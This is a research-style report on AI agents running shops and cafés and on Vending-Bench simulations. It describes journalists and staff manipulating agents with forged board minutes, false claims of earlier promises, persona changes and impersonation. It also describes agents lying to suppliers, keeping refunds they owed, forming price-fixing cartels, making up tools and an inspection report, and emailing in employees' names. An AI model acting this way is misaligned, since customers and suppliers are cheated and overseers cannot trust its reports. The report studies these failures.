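Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 cases. Stan reports that it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no step that affected the employee's contract. LobsterBlog counts 27 times that Luna answered a late arrival with "no worries", though that total must include other staff. By then, according to Andon Labs, the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory".

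Lateness wasn't the only problem. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, reports that the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. On another day, as the employee was leaving, Luna told them to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Luna could do little to enforce the instruction because it couldn't physically stop the employee, and it couldn't mind the till itself.

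Eventually, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In a statement quoted by Pirate Wires, Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge". Barmann thought the company seemed to have led Luna to the decision.

That suspicion is reasonable, because a request to look up a rule that someone has broken many times, and then judge whether that person is suitable, points towards one answer. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether Luna would ever have dismissed anyone unprompted. It is better evidence that Luna tolerated the rule-breaking for months when nobody prompted it to act. Like Claudius, which soon went back to giving discounts, Luna could write a sensible policy but didn't keep to it.

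Lukas Petersson similarly said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Andon Labs considers the lapse typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and acting on their own initiative. Petersson is more worried about future models. He told *Inc.*, a business magazine, that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live with such managers.

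Luna then rushed to replace the employee who was always late. It recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and had already missed an interview.

The dismissal also drew attention to how Luna supervises people. It can watch the staff through the security cameras, and Moneywise reports that it changed the handbook after seeing an employee use a phone during a quiet period. In KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a radio report from the shop, some campaigners treat the episode as a warning about "robo-bosses". Guaranteed pay and human review protect the staff at Andon Market, but those protections come from Andon Labs, not the agent, and another employer could use the same kind of agent without them.

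### People who did not choose to take part

The staff knew that they were working for an AI, and most customers at Andon Market can easily tell that an AI runs the shop. But Willison objects that the café experiment takes up the time of suppliers and public officials who never agreed to take part. In one of his examples, Mona sent the Swedish police a sketch of a street it had never seen to get a permit for outdoor seating, according to the summary of his post in Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*.

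The Associated Press counted the same permit among Mona's successes. Both judgements can be correct, because the agent did obtain the permit, but police officers had to deal with an invented drawing. An account of what an agent achieved without its owners' help can easily omit the help it received from everyone else. A single café creates little extra work for outsiders, but the burden would matter more if thousands of agents submitted forms of the same quality, since an agent can write a form in moments and an official needs much longer to check it.

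Selling food adds a health risk. An associate professor of industrial economics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm compared the café experiment to opening Pandora's box and asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. A café manager is normally responsible for noticing spoiled food. Mona can't see or smell the food, so it relies on the baristas, who take their orders from Mona. InternetUA's article mentions no food poisoning at the café, but the question of who is liable should be answered before a case occurs.

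In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs' founders deny wanting a worldwide chain of AI-run shops and defend their businesses by saying that "this future is coming regardless". In its safety report, the company says it aims to expose problems before they can cause widespread harm. This is a good reason to run the shops, and the forgotten handbook is the kind of problem they are meant to expose. But this aim doesn't answer Willison's point about consent. Andon Labs could still pursue it while having a person check messages to officials and suppliers before they are sent, although the company would learn less about how an agent behaves alone.

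### Whether the shops can yield proper results

SFGate's reporter wrote that even someone with little scientific training could see the project was not set up "to yield proper results". Barmann wrote that the shop had no clear purpose beyond marketing the company, though he added that it could be an early sign of what will happen at ordinary businesses.

Andon Market has serious faults as a test of whether an AI can run a shop profitably. There is no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with, and a new boutique on an expensive street might lose $40,000 in its first months whoever ran it. Journalists and curious visitors make up an unknown share of the customers. Andon Labs also steps in at times, as it did over the handbook. The café has the further problem that its model changed partway through, when the novelty was fading and the season was changing, so any difference between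 Gemini and GPT-5.5 could have other causes.

The objection is weaker against Andon Labs's stated aim. A single case can show that a type of failure exists, such as an agent scheduling a delivery to a locked door, even if it can't show how common the failure is. But the company also draws broader conclusions. It says that both businesses have improved noticeably with each better model and that it expects them to make a profit in time. With one shop, one café and no published measure of quality, outsiders can't check whether the businesses have improved, and the café's sales in November give little support to the expectation of profit.

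### Pion

In September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it would let other people use Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses. Pion gives an AI agent email, a phone, banking, a web browser and a secure computing environment, and keeps the agent running so an owner can hand over an existing company or a new idea. Andon Labs released Pion as a research preview with a waiting list.

Andon Labs says the release will allow far more experiments, in many more industries, than the company could run itself. If fifty cafés used the same agent, researchers could see whether missed bread orders were typical or specific to Stockholm, which the evidence so far can't show. Some owners might also compare the agent with the manager it replaced. But researchers would learn this only if owners reported failures as well as successes, and owners may prefer not to publicize their AI's mistakes.

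Andon Labs is also offering the platform to other businesses while both of its own public ones lose money, and it would benefit commercially from more users whether or not their agents did well. According to technews, the company accepts that large numbers of neglected autonomous businesses could cause more accidents, and it argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. Such monitoring could catch a repeated order for gloves, but it would have more difficulty with a drawing of a street that neither the agent nor the monitor had ever seen.

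## How customer pressure differs from simulated demand

Vending-Bench models most customers as an equation that turns prices into sales, and the rest send emails demanding refunds. Customers in an office also haggle, make friends with the agent and find out what it charged someone else, which the simulated customers can't do. Office customers come back, joke with the agent, and ask for favours in a Slack channel where their colleagues can read the reply.

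A discount therefore has different effects in a simulation and in an office. In the earlier soda example, the agent paid $1.00 per can. Cutting the price from $2.00 to $1.50 raised sales from 6 cans a day to 8.25 and lowered daily profit from $6.00 to about $4.13. In an office, people can ask for the lower price after they have decided to buy. If all six buyers did so, the agent would still sell six cans but make $3.00.

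### Discounts, free goods and a $1 sale

At the first shop in Anthropic's office, employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes. According to Anthropic, it then let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

Some employees lied to Claudius. Logan Graham of Anthropic told CBS News that a member of his team got $200 out of it by claiming that Claudius had already promised a discount. ITC.ua put the first shop's total loss at about $200 as well. But another employee complained about paying $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet.

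In the most extreme case, described in the Andon Labs safety report of August 2025, the agent ran a "Happy Hour" promotion that priced everything at $1, including special orders. It accepted an order for three tungsten cubes and a Tesla Cybertruck pickup truck at $1 each.

One customer saw nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, an even exchange. The customer told it to redo the sum, and it agreed that 1,000 × $50 came to $50,000 of credit.

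The agent also let the customer pay the $1,000 out of his new $50,000 credit. That left him with $49,000 of credit for no money, or $48,987 after $13 of Happy Hour orders. If he had paid in cash, the shop would still have been $49,000 worse off at shelf prices, but it would have received $1,000 in cash. The remaining credit was about three and a half times what all seven of Andon Labs' machines had taken in since they opened.

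The agent later listed the $1,000 as a "major cash injection" in a message to Andon Labs, although it had agreed to accept its own credit as payment. It then cancelled the Happy Hour orders, so the shop did not lose the $49,000, which only measures how bad the decision was.

Another customer had earlier persuaded the agent to put scores for trust and business in every message. The agent gave the buyer of the $50,000 credit 10 out of 10 for both. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed far more interested in these scores than in profit. In effect, the customer had given the agent a second goal, which no customer in Vending-Bench can do.

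### Customers who took over decisions

In the second phase of Project Vend, a joke about what to name the new manager agent nearly put an employee in its job. Staff were voting on the name, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Anthropic reports that Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen.

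At one of Andon Labs' other sites, an agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. Anthropic employees also tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price, and persuaded it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or phrase. The emoji cost nothing, but customers could easily add a standing instruction to those the owners had written.

A customer who gains authority over the business can do more damage than one who wins a discount. A discount reduces the profit on one sale, but a customer whom the agent accepts as its chairman could change every price. Buyers in the simulation cannot change who runs the business.

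### The newspaper's test

In late 2025, Anthropic gave Claudius tougher customers by putting it in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. The fullest account is the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine. The test lasted three weeks and covered two versions of the agent.

The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so the agent relied on people to pay and on Stern to record what she put on the shelves. Claudius started with $1,000 and took requests on Slack.

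| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Manager agent | None | Seymour Cash |
| Purchases | A person approved each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 alone |
| Time in use | About one week | About two weeks |
| Outcome | All prices at zero and more than $1,000 in the red | All prices at zero again |

The first version of Claudius was strict while only a few people could write to it. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions, and it turned down cigarettes because selling them requires a licence. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it to adopt a fictional identity with different beliefs about money, and Claudius announced a two-hour event in which everything would be free. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company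 rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price to zero.

Around the same time, Claudius bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation, which may be why the loss in its headline is only hundreds of dollars. Stern had to approve each purchase in the first version, so she presumably approved these. Human approval protected the shop much less at the newspaper than at Andon Labs' own sites, where the reviewers wanted the business to survive.

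The second version ended the free offer and, for a while, rejected requests for special stock and lower prices. The journalist who had written the 140 messages then presented forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash that the minutes looked fabricated. Seymour Cash replied that it would stay in charge unless a named board member confirmed the meeting. After the two agents discussed the matter further, Seymour Cash accepted the documents, and everything became free again.

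It is hard to tell how much better the second version was, because it had a newer model and a manager but also faced journalists with a week of practice. Graham said that earlier models would have done far worse and that the newspaper's staff were the most eloquent testers he had seen. He also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic offers to the public, so an ordinary version of Claude might not have given in as easily.

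### Whether training for helpfulness is to blame

Anthropic and Andon Labs both trace these concessions to the way developers train language models. A chatbot is supposed to help its user, but a shopkeeper often has to disappoint people. Anthropic suspects that its agents made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Andon Labs describes all of its agents as very sycophantic, meaning they flatter people and agree too readily.

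Several facts support this explanation. Andon Labs' agents gave discounts after the company explicitly told them not to. Claudius agreed that its staff discount made no sense, dropped it, and brought it back within days. The Happy Hour agent needed no extra information to see that selling $50 of credit for $1 would lose money. Reminders of the profit goal often worked, which fits an agent that goes along with whoever spoke to it last, whether the advice is good or bad.

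Other explanations fit some incidents better. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss because it didn't know what they cost. After Anthropic fixed this in the second phase, Claudius became much better at dealing with honest customers. But not knowing costs can't explain why it gave away a bag of chips, since giving an item away loses money whatever it cost.

Weak procedures explain another group of failures. Claudius had no reliable record of earlier promises to check the $200 discount claim against, and no proper system for counting votes. At an Andon Labs site, people copied an employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to sell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only a name, so the agent could not tell the impostors from the real employee. A person still had to approve the final purchase, and no order went through. The newspaper's forged minutes are harder to explain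 this way, because the agents suspected a forgery and knew how to check, but accepted the minutes anyway.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules at the newspaper's shop because conversation had filled its context window. This explanation fits a collapse after 140 messages, but not the Happy Hour credit, which the agent granted within a few messages. The number of customers also grew from a handful to nearly 70 in the same period, which could have overwhelmed the agent, as many simultaneous requests did in the trial at Fortune.

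The models may also have had poor judgement. In its report, Andon Labs says that no human would sell a Cybertruck for $1 and blames a lack of general reasoning as well as a wish to please. These two causes are hard to separate because the customer usually wanted the bad decision, but two cases at the first Anthropic shop do separate them. Claudius passed up the $100 offer for Irn-Bru, which would have pleased the customer and made a profit, and it kept its price for Coke Zero after a customer criticised that price. An agent that only wanted to please would probably have accepted the offer and changed the price.

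Helpfulness training is therefore a good explanation for concessions that an agent made against clear instructions, but a weaker one for the overall losses. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to give two differently trained versions of a model the same tools, records and customers. Nobody has published such a test. Andon Labs has since described worse conduct in recent Claude models, so an explanation based on 2025 models may not apply to newer ones.

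### Unusually hostile customers

Few shops serve people whose job is to find faults in AI systems, or reporters who will get a better story if the shop fails. Andon Labs chose its sites partly because they have such customers. It says it may look for less hostile sites if models become aware of how unusual their situation is.

Customer pressure at Anthropic also faded. After months of testing Claudius, employees had come to see a shop run by an AI as normal and were losing interest in tricking the agent, so Anthropic brought in the newspaper.

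This makes it harder to measure improvement, because the number of discounts depends on how often people ask as well as on how often the agent agrees. Suppose employees ask for 100 discounts in a month and the agent grants half of them. If they later ask for only 20 and it still grants half, discounts fall from 50 to 10. This 80% drop is about as large as the one Anthropic reported after it introduced the manager, but the agent would be just as easy to persuade as before. Anthropic has not published the number of requests.

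Typical customers might never try any of this, but a few who do can make a shop fail. One person at the Happy Hour obtained more credit than seven machines had earned from over 500 users. Customers also learn from one another, so a shop known for giving things away would attract people who want free things. A limit on what the agent can give away, like the $80 limit on orders at the newspaper, protects a shop even when the agent is easy to persuade.

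Petersson gives little weight to the problem of lying customers in his forecasts. He told Fortune that AI was "zero years away" from running a vending machine operation, two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care. He named regulation and physical unpredictability as the main obstacles.

### What the public shops show about ordinary customers

Andon Market in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm have customers who aren't paid to test AI, but the two businesses provide little evidence about customer pressure. The accounts of visits to Andon Market that Slashdot quotes don't mention anyone asking for a discount.

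Luna's resistance to customer pressure is untested, so the lack of giveaways doesn't show that it is firm. Customers at Andon Market talk to the agent briefly while they pay, with a human clerk nearby. They have no shared channel where they could wear it down over several days or see what it has granted others. The café doesn't test its agent's resistance either, because baristas serve the customers. The best-known mistakes there, such as the 120 eggs quoted by Willison, were in ordering. These arrangements may protect a shop better than any change to the model.

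Luna's regular conversations are with its staff, who did get concessions. Luna tolerated one employee's lateness for months and at first agreed to let them charge snacks to the company card. Stan describes a forgotten lateness policy, which could explain the first concession as well as leniency could, but is a weaker explanation for the second. These agents don't grant every staff request, though. Mona's barista never got the sandwich fridge he asked for.

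Customers can still haggle most freely at office machines. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs has machines at the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Customers there may have become less hostile as the novelty wore off, but they know far more about language models than most shoppers do.

### Real and simulated users on the same tasks

Two research groups have directly measured how an agent's results change when people replace simulated customers. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests, such as returning an order or changing a flight, for a fictional retailer or airline. The agent has to follow the company's policy and make the right changes in a database, which a program then checks. Normally a second language model plays the customer, but the researchers gave the same instructions to people instead.

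*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer. The agent, GPT-5.2, attempted 165 tasks, and three separate groups of people covered the full set. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%.

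The researchers call this an "easy mode" and link it to the behavior of simulated customers, who tend to give their details at the start and stay polite when the agent makes a mistake. A real customer might give only a first name and say that something needs returning, so the agent has to ask for the rest. People also got annoyed and accused the agent of being unreasonable, while simulated customers were more likely to try another approach. Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions by matching words across whole conversations, so they can't show that a particular mistake by the agent caused a reaction.

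In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used fewer tasks but a wider range of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most of their nine groups. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

To choose the tasks, the researchers first had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each one. They then took three tasks at each of the six possible scores, from zero successes to five, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time when people in the United States played the customer.

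The small difference in averages hides larger ones at particular levels. The researchers measured these with a calibration error, which is the average gap between the two success rates:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of conversations at that level × |success with people − success with simulated customers|)

The agent never completed the hardest tasks with simulated customers, but it completed them 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, its success rate with people was 39.0%, or 21 points lower. The average gap across all six difficulty levels was 15.1 points.

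Chance could explain part of the first gap. An agent that can complete a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row. Some of the "hardest" tasks were therefore probably easier than they looked, and the agent would have done better on a second attempt with any customer. The second gap is more convincing because GPT-4o averaged 67.8% on the full set of retail tasks, so chance alone should raise a 60% score slightly rather than lower it to 39%. But each level had only three tasks, so one odd task could change the result a lot.

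The table compares the main results. GPT-4o played the customer in the behaviour figures from Zhou and colleagues, and the highest success rate comes from the most favourable simulated customer.

| Measure | Simulated customers | People | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success, 165 tasks | Up to 77.8% | 63.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Agent's success, 18 tasks (US participants) | 50% by design | 45.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
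| Polite customer messages | 49.0% | 15.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer messages with polite words | 39.2% | 19.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Short customer messages | 1.0% | 29.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer messages with a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Failures caused by the agent alone | 48.9% | 24.5% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Failures caused by the customer alone | 40.0% | 62.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |

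The last two rows come from 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, which the researchers read and classified themselves. Most failures with people began when the customer misunderstood the task, was unclear or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would mostly see the agent's own errors and might never prepare it for confused customers.

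Simulated customers usually make an agent look better than it is, and how much better depends on which model plays the customer and which people the agent will serve. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent with different models playing the customer, and its success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. With real people, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively. A test with one kind of simulated customer would not show these differences.

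More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, success and ratings into a score out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated customer scored 76.0. When the researchers told a model to behave more like the people they had observed, some habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling simulated customers to be less polite, which reduced the error for the groups where it had been largest.

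Of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. They considered a third of those it marked as successes incomplete or unsuccessful. Either judgement can be wrong, because the check can reject an acceptable solution, and a customer who can't see the database may believe that a refund has gone through when it hasn't.

Participants in both studies were playing a role in a single short conversation. They had no reason to cheat the agent, didn't get to keep anything it gave away, and couldn't return the next day with a better argument. The agent in the larger study still did worse with them than with most simulated customers, so ordinary confusion and impatience may be enough to hurt its performance. Customers at the office shops also deliberately manipulated the agents, which neither study measured.

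These results apply most directly to the parts of Vending-Bench in which a language model plays a person. In the first version, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails. When GPT-4o played a customer in τ-bench, it was polite about three times as often as people were. It may have been just as accommodating when it played suppliers, which would have made bargaining too easy. The sales equation raises a different problem because it involves no conversation that could be made more realistic.

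Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the agents rank the same. Andon Labs could do this by letting people write to the agent as customers in a few Vending-Bench runs and comparing its final balance with the balance in runs without them. Participants would need to be allowed to keep what they talked the agent into giving them, or they would have little reason to try as hard as the journalists did.

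## Dishonest conduct in simulations and in shops

In 2025, Andon Labs' agents ran small vending businesses in offices and gave away so much stock and credit to customers who asked that they made no profit. In the company's simulations of such businesses a year later, agents made money partly by keeping refunds they owed, lying to suppliers to get lower prices and fixing prices with rivals. The two settings differed in their models, their instructions, the presence of rivals and what the agents believed about the people they dealt with, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

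### Errors, inventions and lies

An agent may say something false by mistake, such as when it misremembers a price. It may also invent an answer to please the person asking, such as describing a returns policy it doesn't know. Or it may deceive someone for gain, for example by making up a rival's offer to get a discount.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the figure up on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies, since a model that has lost track of the true figure can still bluff without saying so in its reasoning. Refusing a refund or fixing prices doesn't require a false statement, so a count of lies leaves out some of the worst conduct.

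### What the simulated agents did

The table shows the conduct Andon Labs reported in successive models during 2026. A dash means the published accounts used here don't cover the point.

| Model | Dealings with suppliers | Refunds | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Lied about loyalty and rival quotes | Promised but not paid | Organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | No lies found | No lies found | Yes, but less often |
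| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Invented a rival quote | Considered not paying | Started every cartel in five Arena games |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Invented rival quotes | Almost none paid | In all six Arena games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | No lies found | $655 paid | Broke two truces |
| Kimi K3 (July) | – | – | Broke one truce |
| GPT-6 Astra (by September) | Never lied | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Invented past prices | Refused | None |
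| GPT-6 Sol (September) | Lied and kept goods it had not paid for | – | None |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | Lied and hid duplicate shipments | Mostly refused | None |

Claude Opus 4.6 offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it, according to the business magazine Inc. In its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars. Claude World, a blog for Claude users that quotes Andon Labs' report, adds that the agent got a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. The agent had actually ordered from competitors too and would place only one more order with the supplier.

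The refunds made up a small part of the agent's success, since even $999 would have been about an eighth of its average final balance of $8,018. The lie to the supplier could have been worth more, because a lower wholesale price increases the profit on every item.

In the competitive version, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel, and Futurism reports that it celebrated when the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. When rivals ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a high markup, which is hard bargaining but not dishonest.

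Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors. Andon Labs found no sign of their deception, but the model still fixed prices. In one run, it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. When it turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than the gains from collusion.

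Claude Fable 5 partly reversed the improvement. In another Andon Labs business simulation, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, and the share about coordination was more than twice as high. These figures imply at least twelve times as many emails about coordination.

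Some of the conduct that Andon Labs criticises is less clearly wrong. NeuronFeed, a news summary site, reports that Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its rivals' higher prices. The written refusal may have been misleading, but matching a competitor's price without any agreement is generally legal in the United States.

### The July and September rounds

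In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that Opus 5 first resisted price-fixing because it is illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed it anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol argued that Opus 5 should be disqualified, and Opus 5 responded with threats and bribes. But Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

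Opus 5 broke 11 truces, usually by undercutting its rivals. This was dishonest towards them, but customers would have benefited from the lower prices. Its treatment of customers was worse. TechRepublic reports that it paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference was about $108 a game, or 1% of what Opus 5 averaged when it ran the business alone. The two agents may have received different numbers of complaints, but Opus 5 seems to have treated its customers badly to save very little money.

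It did at least stop short of telling customers that it had paid refunds when it hadn't, as Opus 4.6 had done.

The September round produced the most detailed evidence of lying to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. The model then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied a list of real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. The reduction was nearly uniform, so these were not memory errors.

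GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of concealing duplicate shipments from suppliers. A written policy can guide an agent's conduct for the rest of the year, whereas a single lie may drop out of its context window.

### False statements in real shops

In the office shops, agents mostly invented things to please people. When Axel Backlund asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it placed orders on Amazon, the agent described a tool that logged into the company's account, filled the cart and stopped before payment. Andon Labs had given it no such tool. When Backlund said he doubted the tool existed, the agent replied that the tool ran on a separate server, then named it and listed its inputs.

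Backlund warned the agent that the company might replace its model or shut it down for lying. The agent promised to stop preparing carts in advance and send product links instead, but never admitted that it had made up the tool. It gained no money from the story. By the end it may have been trying to avoid blame as well as to please, but the transcript isn't enough to tell these motives apart.

An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, told Lukas Petersson that a pricing team reviewed every price change. When he asked for names, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had none and should not fabricate real ones. It then chose four names and presented them as the team's members.

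Petersson asked the same model for a vending machine's latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. After a long internal discussion, the agent gave him a made-up link and a summary in which the inspection had found no fire hazards. It also claimed to have emailed him the report.

The invented report could have done more harm than a false quote for soda, because someone might have relied on it and skipped a real inspection. It would count as a lie under the rule Andon Labs later used for prices, since the agent's reasoning shows it knew it didn't have the document. An agent can therefore lie even when it is only trying to satisfy a request.

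Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that practically all the deception it had found in its shops was of this kind. It said many other false statements, such as wrong information about a special order, seemed unintentional, and that agents usually corrected them when challenged. The payment account that Claudius made up at Anthropic's shop is harder to classify, because nothing published shows whether this was intentional.

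In the public businesses, Luna described a tea supplier that did not exist, which looks like another answer invented to satisfy a question. Mona sent emails in employees' names. This impersonation is more serious because the recipients might have trusted a person more than an AI. It would be the closest thing in the shops to deceit for gain if Mona did it to get a better response, but an error about its own role if it was only copying the way staff normally sign their emails.

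No clear case has emerged of a shop agent inventing a quote to cheat a supplier or keeping a refund to increase its profit. But such conduct would be harder to detect in a shop than in the simulation. Andon Labs used AI monitors to read short stretches of the shop agents' messages, and the company acknowledges that the monitors often could not check whether a statement was true. In the simulation, researchers can compare an agent's claim with a complete record of the prices it paid.

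### Whether newer models explain the difference

Most of the generous office agents ran on models from 2025, while the reports of cheating begin with a model from February 2026. Developers could have made their models less eager to help and tougher at bargaining in that time.

Novak reports that Anthropic removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents for Opus 4.8, and that Andon Labs thought this training had contributed to earlier models' dishonesty. Opus 4.8 was more honest without it, but also much easier to swindle. The same training could have made other models both better at refusing bad deals and more willing to cheat.

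However, a model can earn well without cheating. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September and never lied. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without lying to suppliers or denying refunds. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* attributes this comparison to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has an interest in it, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. The September report also describes GPT-5.5's price claims as accurate.

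Conduct doesn't always get worse with each release. Opus 5.5's predecessor had joined or proposed a cartel in every game, but Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, though it still lied to suppliers. Models therefore differ in which kinds of misconduct they avoid, and training probably explains much of the difference.

Newer models have also run real shops. Mona moved to GPT-5.5, one of the more honest models in the simulation, and Luna has used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Neither business has provided evidence that its agent cheats customers, but journalists who visit a shop can't read the agent's emails to suppliers. Researchers would learn more if a model that cheated often in the simulation, such as Opus 5, ran a shop where they could check its messages.

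In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, said it was possible but less likely that the chatbots people use could be lying to them, because developers put models through final stages of alignment training before release. This offers limited reassurance about the later results, because Andon Labs paid usage fees for the models it tested in September, which suggests they were finished products rather than early laboratory versions.

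### The instruction to do whatever it takes

Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. In the Arena, each agent has to make more money than the others. The shop agents had milder instructions. Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit, and Andon Labs told Mona to make a profit and be friendly.

An agent could reasonably take the stronger instruction as permission to play a ruthless game, and people who betray allies in the board game Diplomacy don't become dishonest in the rest of their lives. But an employer who tells a shop manager to do whatever it takes to meet a target still expects the manager to obey the law and pay refunds. An agent that abandons those limits because of one forceful sentence is a poor choice for a job in which owners often demand better results.

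Andon Labs gives every model the same instructions, so the wording of the instructions can't explain why models differ. GPT-6 Astra had the same target as the models that lied. The wording might explain part of the difference between simulations and shops, if it brings out misconduct in models that are prone to it. To test this, researchers would have to tell the same model to do "whatever it takes" in some runs and to "make a profit honestly" in others. No one has published such a comparison for Vending-Bench.

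Research on other tasks suggests that the wording would matter. TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI systems that manage other AI systems, an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But a clear rule doesn't guarantee good conduct. Office agents kept giving discounts after Andon Labs told them not to.

### Rivals and missing penalties

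Agents colluded in the Arena but not in the office shops, because the shops had no rivals to fix prices with. Rivals don't explain the lies to suppliers, since Opus 5.5 invented price histories and Grok 4.7 misquoted another wholesaler's price while each was running a business alone.

The agents also had different opportunities to cheat. In Anthropic's first shop, Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler, and Claudius did not spend a year bargaining with dozens of suppliers. At the company's office machines, staff paid refunds by hand, so an agent couldn't keep a customer's money by ignoring an email.

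The simulations and the real shops also differed in their penalties. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens and that there was no clear penalty for it. Agents could report misconduct to the simulation's management, but TechRepublic, citing TechCrunch, says that every report received the same automatic reply and management never acted. At a real shop in an office, a customer who didn't get a refund could complain in front of colleagues or tell Andon Labs. An agent that responds only to penalties would behave better there, even if it cared no more about its customers.

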